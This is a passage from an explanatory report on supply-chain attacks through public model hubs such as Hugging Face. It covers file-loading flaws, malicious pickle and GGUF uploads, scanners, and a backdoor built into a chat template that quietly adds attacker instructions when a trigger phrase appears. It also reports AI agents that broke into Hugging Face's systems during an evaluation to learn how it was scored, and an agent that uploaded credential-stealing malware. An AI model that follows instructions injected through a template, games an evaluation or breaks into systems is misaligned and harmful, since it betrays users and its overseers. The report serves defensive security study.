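| Transformers | CVE-2026-75104 | Up to 5.15.0 | Make the library read files outside the folder | 6.8 |

None of these flaws let an attacker run code, and all three were rated as giving an attacker no way to change data on the machine. Accelerate could hang if an index file pointed to a named pipe, a special kind of file that supplies data only when another program writes to it. If no program does, the loader waits indefinitely. This is a nuisance for one user but could block a service that loads models automatically.

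Reading a private file also does limited harm by itself, because the file is read on the victim's own computer and the uploader still needs a way to see its contents, or at least to learn whether it exists. That seems most likely on a shared service that loads models chosen by its customers and shows them the results or error messages. There, a malicious index might give one customer access to another's private weights.

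The same researcher may have found at least two of the flaws. VulnCheck credits George Chen with finding the Diffusers flaw, and its advisory *Hugging Face Transformers Path Traversal via Checkpoint Index* credits an account called geo-chen. Someone who finds this mistake in one library has good reason to check others that read the same kind of file.

The records don't make clear which versions of Accelerate and Transformers are safe. The Accelerate record lists 1.14.0 as both the last affected version and the fixed version, and the Transformers record lists no fixed version. For Diffusers, VulnCheck identifies the code change that corrected the flaw, so any release that includes that change should be safe. Until the records improve, anyone who must load an unfamiliar split model can open its index in a text editor and check that every entry is a plain file name.

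### How a chat template can add hidden text

A chat template produces more text for the model than the user sees in the chat window. Much of the extra text is legitimate, such as a description of the tools the model can use. A template can also use conditions to add text only in certain conversations.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* how an attacker can use such a condition to create a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Let m be the conversation, T(m) the text that the original template produces, and h a hidden instruction. The altered template T′ then works as follows:

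T′(m) = h + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

The plus sign means the template puts h in front of the rest, as a system message. This is the part of the text that normally holds instructions from whoever runs the model, and developers train chat models to give these instructions priority over the user's. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase that the attacker expects people to type, so the attacker needs no contact with the victim.

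Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so tests that leave the trigger out can't reveal a difference. Comparing the weights wouldn't reveal one either, because the attacker hasn't changed them. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that places the hidden instruction after the system message.

In 2024 a researcher reported that llama-cpp-python, a tool for using llama.cpp from Python, ran templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could execute commands (CVE-2024-34359). The developers fixed this by confining templates to a restricted environment. But the backdoor works just as well in that environment, because it uses only features that every template needs.

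### What the laboratory tests measured

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen open-weight models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger. In the first test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, and each model answered 500 questions under each condition. In the second, the hidden instruction was to include a link the attacker chose.

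| What the researchers measured | Altered template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | About 90% | 15% |
| Replies with a visible link | 0% | 90% |
| Replies with a link hidden in the formatting code | 0% | 81% |
| Replies with a link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe for a user who didn't already know the right ones. For example, one model output "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia.

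In some model families, the larger models were more vulnerable. With the trigger present, Llama's 1-billion-weight model answered 19% of the questions correctly, while its 70-billion-weight model answered 0.2%. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following hidden ones, but note that their study does not prove this. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-4B, which answered 68% correctly, far more than some smaller models. All eighteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

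The researchers also ran three of the models in four programs: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Results in the other three programs differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. This is expected because each program runs the template before the model receives any text, so switching programs offers no protection.

The results varied more for agents. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with a hidden instruction to do something the user had not asked for. With the trigger, GPT-OSS-20B carried out the attacker's task in 69% of cases, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in only 19%. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning before acting. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

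On a second set of tasks, Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool in 34% of cases, compared with 17% with the original template and no trigger. The effect was much clearer for Mistral-8B, which chose the attacker's tool in 83% of cases.

Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads, did little to help. These defences aim to stop the model from following instructions in outside material, but the altered template puts its instruction among the trusted ones. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its normal tasks.

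In a more realistic demonstration, a web-browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop. The template added its instruction as soon as the payment form appeared, and in all four trials the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase normally. Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate. Düzgün found in November 2026 that attackers had since uploaded poisoned templates to Hugging Face.

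### Checking a template

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio in June 2025. Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system but said it would consider the problem in future changes to the site. The makers of LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Under both responses, users have to check templates themselves, and most don't know that a template can contain hidden instructions.

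Unlike the weights, a template is readable. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines when they altered templates. These lines are easy to miss in a file of several hundred lines, but they stand out when the file is compared with the original developer's published template. The researchers released a tool that makes this comparison for GGUF files. It will also flag harmless changes, because many organisations adapt templates to their own needs, so someone still has to read the lines that differ.

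A hub could do much of the work of checking chat templates for its users. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates among them. A small team could read all of these and then check only new ones.

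## Which attacks have been found on public hubs, and how common are they?

Since 2024, security researchers have repeatedly found repositories on Hugging Face that could take over users' computers or steal from them. Many of the early ones were probably demonstrations by other researchers, but criminals made several of those from 2026 to get passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power. Such repositories seem to be rare. Düzgün scanned the whole hub in November 2026 and found only five malicious repositories among its 3.27 million model repositories. But the scan covered only certain kinds of attack, and the published download figures don't show how many people were harmed.

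### The finds of 2024 and 2025

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported in 2024 that around 100 models on the hub contained code that would run when someone loaded them. Most were PyTorch models, which normally use pickle. JFrog, which sells software security tools, made this early count while checking every new model on the hub several times a day.

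JFrog's count excludes false alarms but is still a poor guide to the number of attackers. JFrog calls all of these models malicious, but says most came from researchers or bug hunters who wanted to show that they could make code run, for example by opening the calculator on a Mac.

A more worrying model, `baller423/goober2`, when loaded, opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone else run commands on the victim's machine. The connection went to a real address on a South Korean research network. The model soon disappeared, but JFrog found the same code with a different address in `star23/baller13`, whose description page warned people not to download it. To learn what the attacker wanted, JFrog let the code connect from an isolated computer full of fake secrets. Nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day.

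JFrog concluded that the uploaders might be researchers, and criticised them for publishing a working attack. Hugging Face blocked another of star23's models after users reported it. JFrog treats the reports as a sign that those users were victims, but the users may just as well have noticed the danger before loading the file. JFrog gives no download figures and doesn't estimate how many of the 100 uploaders meant harm. Judging by the cases it describes, the number was probably closer to a handful than to dozens.

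In early 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more PyTorch models that opened a reverse shell. It called the technique "nullifAI" because Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged the files. These models also look like experiments. One repository's name was a row of zeros, and neither imitated a well-known model. PyTorch's usual loading function couldn't open the files because the uploader had packed them in the wrong archive format. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*.

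The other repository was called `glockr1/ballr7`, a name similar to those of the "baller" models from the year before. The same person may have made all of these models, but ReversingLabs does not suggest a link. It reported the models in both repositories on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. ReversingLabs published no download figures.

### Thefts and break-ins in 2026

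Attackers continued to upload model files containing reverse shells. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes one uploaded on 27 March 2026 under the name Qwen2. It stayed up for at least three days, until someone reported it and Hugging Face took it down.

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) examines a repository called `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights`, which contained two adapter files in pickle format. When Ali opened them in a controlled environment, they ran commands to identify the user and the machine, collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had marked the repository as unsafe, but people could still download it when Ali reported it on 5 May.

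Ali considered the behaviour malicious, although the word "test" in the name and the simple commands suggest a demonstration. Someone who only wanted to show that code could run would not have needed to collect strangers' environment variables. The case shows that the danger of pickle adapters is real, though these files would mainly have threatened people who opened them without PyTorch's restricted mode.

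Two days later, a much more popular fake, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, appeared among the hub's trending repositories. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

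The script, `loader.py`, first printed fake training results to look like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without an error message. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository.

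The fake Privacy Filter repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account, `anthfu`, that contained nearly the same script. They had been on the hub since 24 April and used the names of DeepSeek, Qwen and other popular models.

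In July an attack reached Hugging Face's own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the company's dataset-processing software, which let the attackers run code on one of its machines. Over a weekend they spread to several internal clusters and stole credentials. AI agents carried out the whole intrusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that the agents were OpenAI's and broke in during a cybersecurity evaluation. An intruder with enough access could replace a trusted model under its real name, which users would be far less likely to notice than a fake from a new account. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (app pages that it hosts for users), and that it had checked its own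 published software and found it clean. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out tampering with models, but METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, and they had little reason to alter public models for that.

### The fake Qwen2 models

In September 2026, an attacker began publishing fake Qwen2 models on Hugging Face to mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. Pluto Security investigated and found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, according to a summary in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker presented the models as small test versions of Qwen2, which someone might load to check that a new server works. The targets were people who use Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for running models on servers with powerful graphics processors.

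The harmful code was in the repositories' custom Python files, so it ran only if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a mining program, disguised it as part of Linux and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also removed any rival miners it found, and some versions opened a reverse shell.

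Pluto Security discovered the first repositories because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts involved, but within days the attacker had uploaded 19 more repositories. A later version could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many companies run such programs, and take over the server. By 31 October, when Antipov's article appeared, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

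By 28 October, `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto Security warned that the number of downloads was not the number of infected servers, but it did find signs of real infections. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl, and nine machines that seemed to belong to one cluster had started mining at the same moment. They stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

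### An AI agent's credential stealer

On 24 November 2026 an AI agent uploaded malware to Hugging Face. JFrog traced the upload to ARTEX, a cyberattack agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to ThreatRoundup, the agent published a fake model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, whose custom code collected passwords and access keys and saved them to another Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine and so published its own API key and database password. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

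The agent also put the harmful code in two pickle files and tried to run commands through the chat template. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block both routes by default. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This repository had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Its code looked for storage folders and database settings that seem to have belonged to one particular company's system.

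Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories on the same day. Only two were fake models. Nine were malformed repositories that the agent used to test how a tokenizer loader behaved, and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no data from real victims, and ThreatRoundup gives no download figures.

### The five GGUF models

Two days later Düzgün carried out the scan for Malspark, a security project, and published the results on 27 November. The five malicious models came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) lists their downloads up to that day.

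| Repository | Downloads by 27 November | How the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| `Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF` | 1,488 | Malware after the weights, and a chat template that made the model print a command to start it |
| `Mir2k/Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF` | 458 | The same, with the malware compressed |
| Three copies of a Qwen3 model from timdedid | 482 in total | A chat template that instructed agents to download and run a script |

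The account Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after expected models, such as Qwen4-27B, presumably so the attacker could fill them when the real models came out. The other two held working model files with a remote access trojan (a program that lets an attacker control the computer from a distance) attached to the end. Programs such as llama.cpp ignore that part, so loading the files in them was harmless.

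For several days the chat templates were harmless too. On 26 November the attacker changed them so that the model began every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. People who downloaded the models before 26 November received the trojan but not the command that would start it.

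The timdedid models targeted agents with access to a command line. Whenever the user's latest message included the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to fetch a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the user had allowed the agent to run commands.

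Reports differ on whether the five models were still online because they describe different dates. Düzgün found all five available on 27 November, and ThreatRoundup repeated this finding on 2 December, giving the original date. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, confirmed this the next day by querying the hub directly.

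But Cornelißen found one of the files still available in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, where its page showed 173 downloads. The file's digital fingerprint matched the malicious model's. Removing a file from a hub also doesn't delete copies that people have already saved.

### What the recent lures have in common

Most of the attackers in 2026 used the name of a model that people were already looking for, such as Privacy Filter, Qwen, Llama or Mistral. Anyone can put a well-known name in the title of a repository, so the account name is more informative than the model name. Mir2k and the account that the AI agent used were both new.

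The attackers also relied less on pickle than those of 2024 and 2025. To infect a machine, they usually needed the user to run a script, allow custom code or paste a command, or an agent to run a command for the user. Many people routinely do these things when they set up an unfamiliar model, and many honest uploaders include scripts, so a request to run `loader.py` looks normal.

All five GGUF models and one of the six repositories from `anthfu` had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. An abliterated model is a copy whose weights someone has edited so that it rarely refuses a request. These labels are useful to an attacker because the original developer seldom publishes such a version. Cornelißen points out that careful users can get the ordinary Qwen model from Alibaba, but usually have to trust a stranger if they want it without refusals.

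Even so, the label is weak evidence of malware. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Five out of 6,500 is about 1 in 1,300. The comparison is rough because the two counts are four months apart and one is based on tags and the other on names. It suggests that models with these labels were hundreds of times more likely than others to contain this kind of attack, but that over 99.9% of them did not. The fake Qwen2 models and the AI agent's models didn't use such labels, so avoiding uncensored models would not have protected anyone from them.

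### How common are malicious repositories?

The five models that Düzgün found amount to

5 / 3,273,389 ≈ 1.5 per million

of all public model repositories, or about 1 in 655,000. However, most of those repositories contain no GGUF files and could not have carried the trojan in this way. Faisal gives the number of GGUF repositories in the scan as 226,310, so among these the rate was

5 / 226,310 ≈ 22 per million

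or about 1 in 45,000. The second figure is more useful to someone who runs models in llama.cpp or LM Studio, although a user's own risk also depends on which accounts they download from.

Düzgün looked only for poisoned chat templates and malware hidden in GGUF files, and both figures are minimums for those attacks. The search covered 572,184 templates and may have missed some cleverly written malicious ones. Its results also reflect a single day. By 26 November, Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories, and the Mir2k templates had been harmless until that day.

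The scan mostly did not cover other kinds of malware. It searched templates and GGUF files, so it would have missed the fake Privacy Filter, which used a separate script, and the fake Qwen2 models, which used custom Python code. If all 31 fake Qwen2 repositories had been online that day and Düzgün had counted them, the total would have risen from five to 36, or 11 per million, so a single attacker can multiply the rate by seven. The five models the scan did find came from only two accounts, and three of them were identical.

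A few days later JFrog found a much larger campaign than any of these. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that advertised fake game cheats and led visitors to a program that stole passwords. These Spaces were ordinary web pages with no AI model behind them, so a count of malicious models would leave them out. But the same accounts had 201 model repositories, some with the same advertisements and others empty. Whether these count as malicious models depends on the definition, but if they do, they outnumber Düzgün's five by forty to one.

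Attackers also use datasets on the hub. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* describes a group that stored malicious Android apps in them. When the group's repository disappeared in late December 2025, a new one with the same underlying code appeared almost immediately. Hugging Face removed the datasets after the security company Bitdefender reported them.

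An older study, *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), gives a much higher rate for models. It presents MalHug, a tool that extracts the code from model files and dataset scripts, traces what that code would do with data on the user's machine, and compares it with known attack patterns. The researchers ran MalHug for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

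| What the researchers searched | Number searched | Malicious | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, for code that runs on loading (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) | Over 705,000 | 91 | About 129 |
| Datasets, for malicious loading scripts (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) | 176,000 | 9 | About 51 |
| All model repositories (Düzgün, 2026) | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1.5 |
| GGUF repositories only (Düzgün, 2026) | 226,310 | 5 | 22 |

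The rate for models in 2024 was more than 80 times the rate for all model repositories in 2026, but the two studies looked for different attacks, so the ratio doesn't measure how the hub's safety changed. Zhao and colleagues looked mainly for malicious code in pickle and similar formats, whereas Düzgün looked for attacks that hardly anyone had tried in 2024. Many of the 91 models were probably demonstrations, since JFrog had found a similar number on the same hub in the same year and attributed most of them to researchers and bug hunters. But Zhao and colleagues also found code for reverse shells and for stealing passwords from browsers, so some of the 91 were clearly capable of harm.

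Such counts also become dated quickly. The study listed GGUF among the secure formats because there was no known way to make a GGUF file run code. That was reasonable, and loading the Mir2k files still didn't run anything. But in 2026 the attackers found that they could get a user or an agent to run the code instead.

No one has published a search of the whole hub for all of these attacks. The available figures suggest that between a few and a few hundred repositories per million are malicious, depending on what counts as malicious. A randomly chosen repository is therefore very unlikely to be malicious, but people don't choose at random, and attackers try to get their repositories to the top of the list.

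### What a download count means

Düzgün explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although the article's headline reads that the five models "Reached 2400+ Victims". The counter had reached 2,807 by the time the models went offline, according to Faisal, and some of the later downloads may have come from researchers who had read about the attack.

Many downloads come from automated systems rather than from people who want to use the model. JFrog scans every new upload several times a day, and Ant Group kept a copy of the hub with hundreds of thousands of models. If Hugging Face's counter includes downloads like these, even an unused repository will show some.

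Attackers can also inflate download, like and star counts. HiddenLayer considered the fake Privacy Filter's 244,000 downloads almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. In the game-cheat campaign, the attackers' accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, gave each other's repositories around 340,000 stars, about 200 per repository. High counts make a repository look trustworthy and help more people find it.

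A real download was only the beginning of the attack in each of these cases.

| Malicious repositories | Downloads | What else had to happen | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | About 244,000 | The user ran the script on Windows | No published number |
| Fake Qwen2 models | Over 32,000 | The user permitted custom code | About $5,000 in cryptocurrency, and nine machines seen mining |
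| AI agent's fake models | No published number | The user permitted custom code, or loaded the files with unsafe settings | None, apart from the agent's own machine |
| Mir2k models | 1,946 by 27 November | The user ran the command that the model printed | Unknown |
| timdedid models | 482 by 27 November | An agent followed the hidden instruction and ran the script | Unknown |

Because of these extra steps, the number of victims is almost certainly lower than the number of downloads, and probably far lower. But Düzgün goes slightly too far in writing that it can't be higher. One employee can download a model and copy it to every server in a company, and the copy on Ollama had its own counter, so the download count alone doesn't set an upper limit.

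Traces of the malware running are better evidence, but they are scarce. Of the campaigns in the table, only the fake Qwen2 models left public signs that they had infected strangers' machines. Investigators could see those signs because cryptocurrency miners send their earnings to a wallet that others can inspect. Password-stealing programs leave no such record, so the lack of known victims in the other cases is only mildly reassuring.

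## How well do scanners and safer file formats protect users?

Scanners detect most of the malicious pickle files researchers have tested, but they also flag many harmless ones, and Hugging Face lets people download flagged files. The safetensors format protects users better because it cannot store executable code. Most of the popular new repositories contain no pickle files, though many older ones still do.

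### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face scans the files in a repository each time the uploader changes something, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. One check uses ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program that recognises many dangerous files but not pickle exploits. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a separate check for those, in which a tool called PickleScan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions and classes it imports. The hub shows this list beside the file and highlights any suspicious entries.

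Scanners from two security companies also check models on Hugging Face. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, the company's scanner, Guardian, has done so since October 2024. It looks for known exploits in pickle and several other formats. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds to determine whether to flag the file. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that this should reduce false alarms, since code in a weights file is not always malicious. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks suspicious files, announced in October 2025 that it was also working with Hugging Face.

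Hugging Face's test repository *unsafe-model* shows what a warning looks like. A line above the list of files reads "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe". The name of the detected import appears beside the file. In this case it is Python's `exec` function, which runs any text as code. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

The warning doesn't block the download. Hugging Face advises the repository's owner to remove the file, but Checkmarx, another security company, points out that anyone can still download and load it. This happened with the malicious `test-lora-weights` adapters. Someone who loads a model by typing its name into a script may never visit the page where the warning appears.

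When the scanners disagree, Hugging Face shows the most severe result. To test these labels, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues uploaded eleven files with the company's permission (*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, 2025). Hugging Face labelled four of the seven malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The seventh got no label because a scanner never finished. Two of the four harmless files were also labelled "Unsafe".

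The two malicious files labeled "Safe" were in Skops, a format that none of the scanners supported. A label such as "not checked" would have been more accurate. Eleven files, several of them chosen to exploit newly discovered flaws, are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, labeling an unchecked file "Safe" is a problem because people rely on the label. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 practitioners said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with built-in scanners. Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs in the study that documented any scanning.

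### Forbidden functions and allowed functions

Some pickle scanners flag any file that imports a function on a list of forbidden functions. ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, mostly works this way. It raises fairly few false alarms but misses attacks that use a function its developers didn't think of. Such a list can never be complete, because every Python library a user installs adds functions that a file could call.

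The opposite design uses a list of allowed functions and flags everything else. This leaves an attacker far fewer functions to choose from, but it flags many harmless files because they use functions that aren't on the list. PyTorch's restricted mode also relies on a list of allowed functions.

How well this design works depends on the list, as two tests of a scanner called Fickling show. Trail of Bits, which develops Fickling, reports in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that the scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. In *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues found that it flagged 99.5% of harmless files. The two teams probably used different lists. Trail of Bits tested one written for machine-learning libraries, while Qin and colleagues describe a default list that allows only a few basic Python types, such as `set` and `bool`. Trail of Bits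 also made its malicious files by inserting code into the clean ones, which may have made them easier to detect than files from real attackers.

Both designs judge a function mainly by its name, but some functions have harmless and harmful uses. Python's `getattr`, for example, looks up a named part of an object. Many image-recognition models need it to load, but an attacker can use it too. A scanner that forbids `getattr` flags all of those models, and one that allows it may miss an attack. Researchers have repeatedly made malicious files that scanners failed to flag, and the nullifAI models also went unflagged on the hub.

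### Why most warnings are false alarms

Malicious files are so rare that even an accurate scanner mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean files and checks a million of them:

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 false alarms

Suppose a hub contains one million harmless files and 100 malicious ones, and a scanner catches every malicious file but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would give 10,100 warnings, of which about 1% would be correct. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would give ten false alarms for every malicious file. A user who looks into several warnings and finds nothing wrong has some reason to ignore the next one.

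Hugging Face's own warnings can also be false alarms. Qin and colleagues looked at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 8,859 pickle files with a scan result from the hub. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Malware is probably less likely to last in popular repositories than elsewhere, so the "unsafe" label may be more reliable for obscure ones.

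By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models, according to figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite. That is about 3.7%, or roughly 280 times the rate of malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found in 2024. Protect AI counts suspicious features as well as outright malware, so the difference isn't an error rate, but it does mean that a flag alone is weak evidence of an attack.

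Many developers use flagged models anyway. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. One of these, a sentiment classifier, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers are taking risks despite public warnings. The code they analysed showed no sign that developers had checked where a model came from, and many developers had turned off security settings. However, many of the flags are probably false alarms, and some developers may have had good reason to ignore them.

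### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

Models made with different libraries need different functions, so no single list of allowed functions suits every model. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make a separate list for each library.

1. PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting with the class that defines the model.
2. It finds the classes of all the objects such a model contains, then the classes of the objects inside those, and so on. It also notes the functions that Python needs to rebuild them.
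3. It saves the results as two lists, one of what a file may import and a shorter one of what it may call.
4. When the user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's normal pickle reader and enforces both lists.

If a file names a class that isn't on the list, PickleBall puts an inactive placeholder in the model and raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder. This lets a model load even if its file contains leftover training information that PickleBall doesn't recognise.

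Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models made with 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past existing scanners. They compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted mode and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer.

| Tool | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
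|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| ModelScan | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

ModelTracer loads a model file and monitors what it does, but raises an alarm only for a few kinds of action, such as opening a network connection, so it missed models that read or changed files on the user's machine.

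PickleBall was as secure as restricted mode in this test and loaded 44 more of the harmless models. It loaded 17 of the 18 models made with flair, the text-analysis library whose developers had turned restricted mode off, while restricted mode loaded none. YOLO models accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mainly because their files sometimes name a component differently than the library does. For most other libraries, PickleBall loaded every model.

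PickleBall takes less than 30 seconds to make the lists of allowed functions for a library, and using them adds about 2% to loading time. But the user has to know which library a model was made with, and Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. An attacker might also be able to do harm by combining functions on the list, although the researchers knew of no such attack.

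### DITTO: judging a function by how a file uses it

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, checks what a file does with a function as well as the function's name. It uses the normal loading software, such as PyTorch, to find the pickle instructions in the file, so it examines the same instructions a real load would run. It then works through them, replacing each risky import or call with a placeholder and recording what the file would have done. DITTO removes the routine steps from this record, which shortens it by almost 90% on average. A language model then classifies the file as either only rebuilding a model or doing something else, based on the steps that remain.

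This lets DITTO accept a YOLO file that uses `getattr` to find part of an image detector. DITTO flagged another file that used Python's `eval` function to run text supplied by the attacker.

The researchers tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, including 83 of the malicious ones that Kellas and colleagues had used.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Seconds per file |
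|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.2 |

The error rates leave out files that a scanner couldn't read. This makes ModelScan look better than it was, since it failed to scan a fifth of the files.

DITTO's results are by far the best in the table, but the test included only 92 malicious files. A scanner that misses 3% of such files would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 92. The results also depend on which language model DITTO uses, normally DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. The files that GPT-4.1-nano missed were obvious demonstrations that did no real damage, such as one that runs a command to print a message. A user would probably still want to know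 that a model file runs commands.

An attacker might also hide text in a file to make the language model classify the file as harmless. This didn't work on DITTO in the researchers' preliminary test, but that is little evidence that DITTO would withstand a determined attacker.

At DITTO's false-alarm rate, a million clean files would produce about 7,000 warnings, compared with 287,000 at PickleScan's rate. People would still have to check those 7,000, but DITTO outputs an explanation of each decision along with the steps behind it, which makes its warnings easier to check than ones that give only a function's name.

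### How far has safetensors replaced pickle?

Safetensors avoids most of this work because the file contains no functions for a scanner to assess. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of the 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues had found it in 44.9% of all popular repositories in March 2025. The earlier figure includes models uploaded over many years, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that new uploaders choose pickle much less often than uploaders used to.

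The older files remain in heavy use. According to Kellas and colleagues, repositories that offered only pickle received more than 400 million downloads a month in early 2025 and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Some newer pickle files are popular too, including one from OpenAI that had 7.2 million downloads a month in Qin and colleagues' data.

A model's popularity is a poor guide to its file format. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded 10% of 66,909 models with the least downloaded 80% and found that safetensors was only slightly more common among the most downloaded models.

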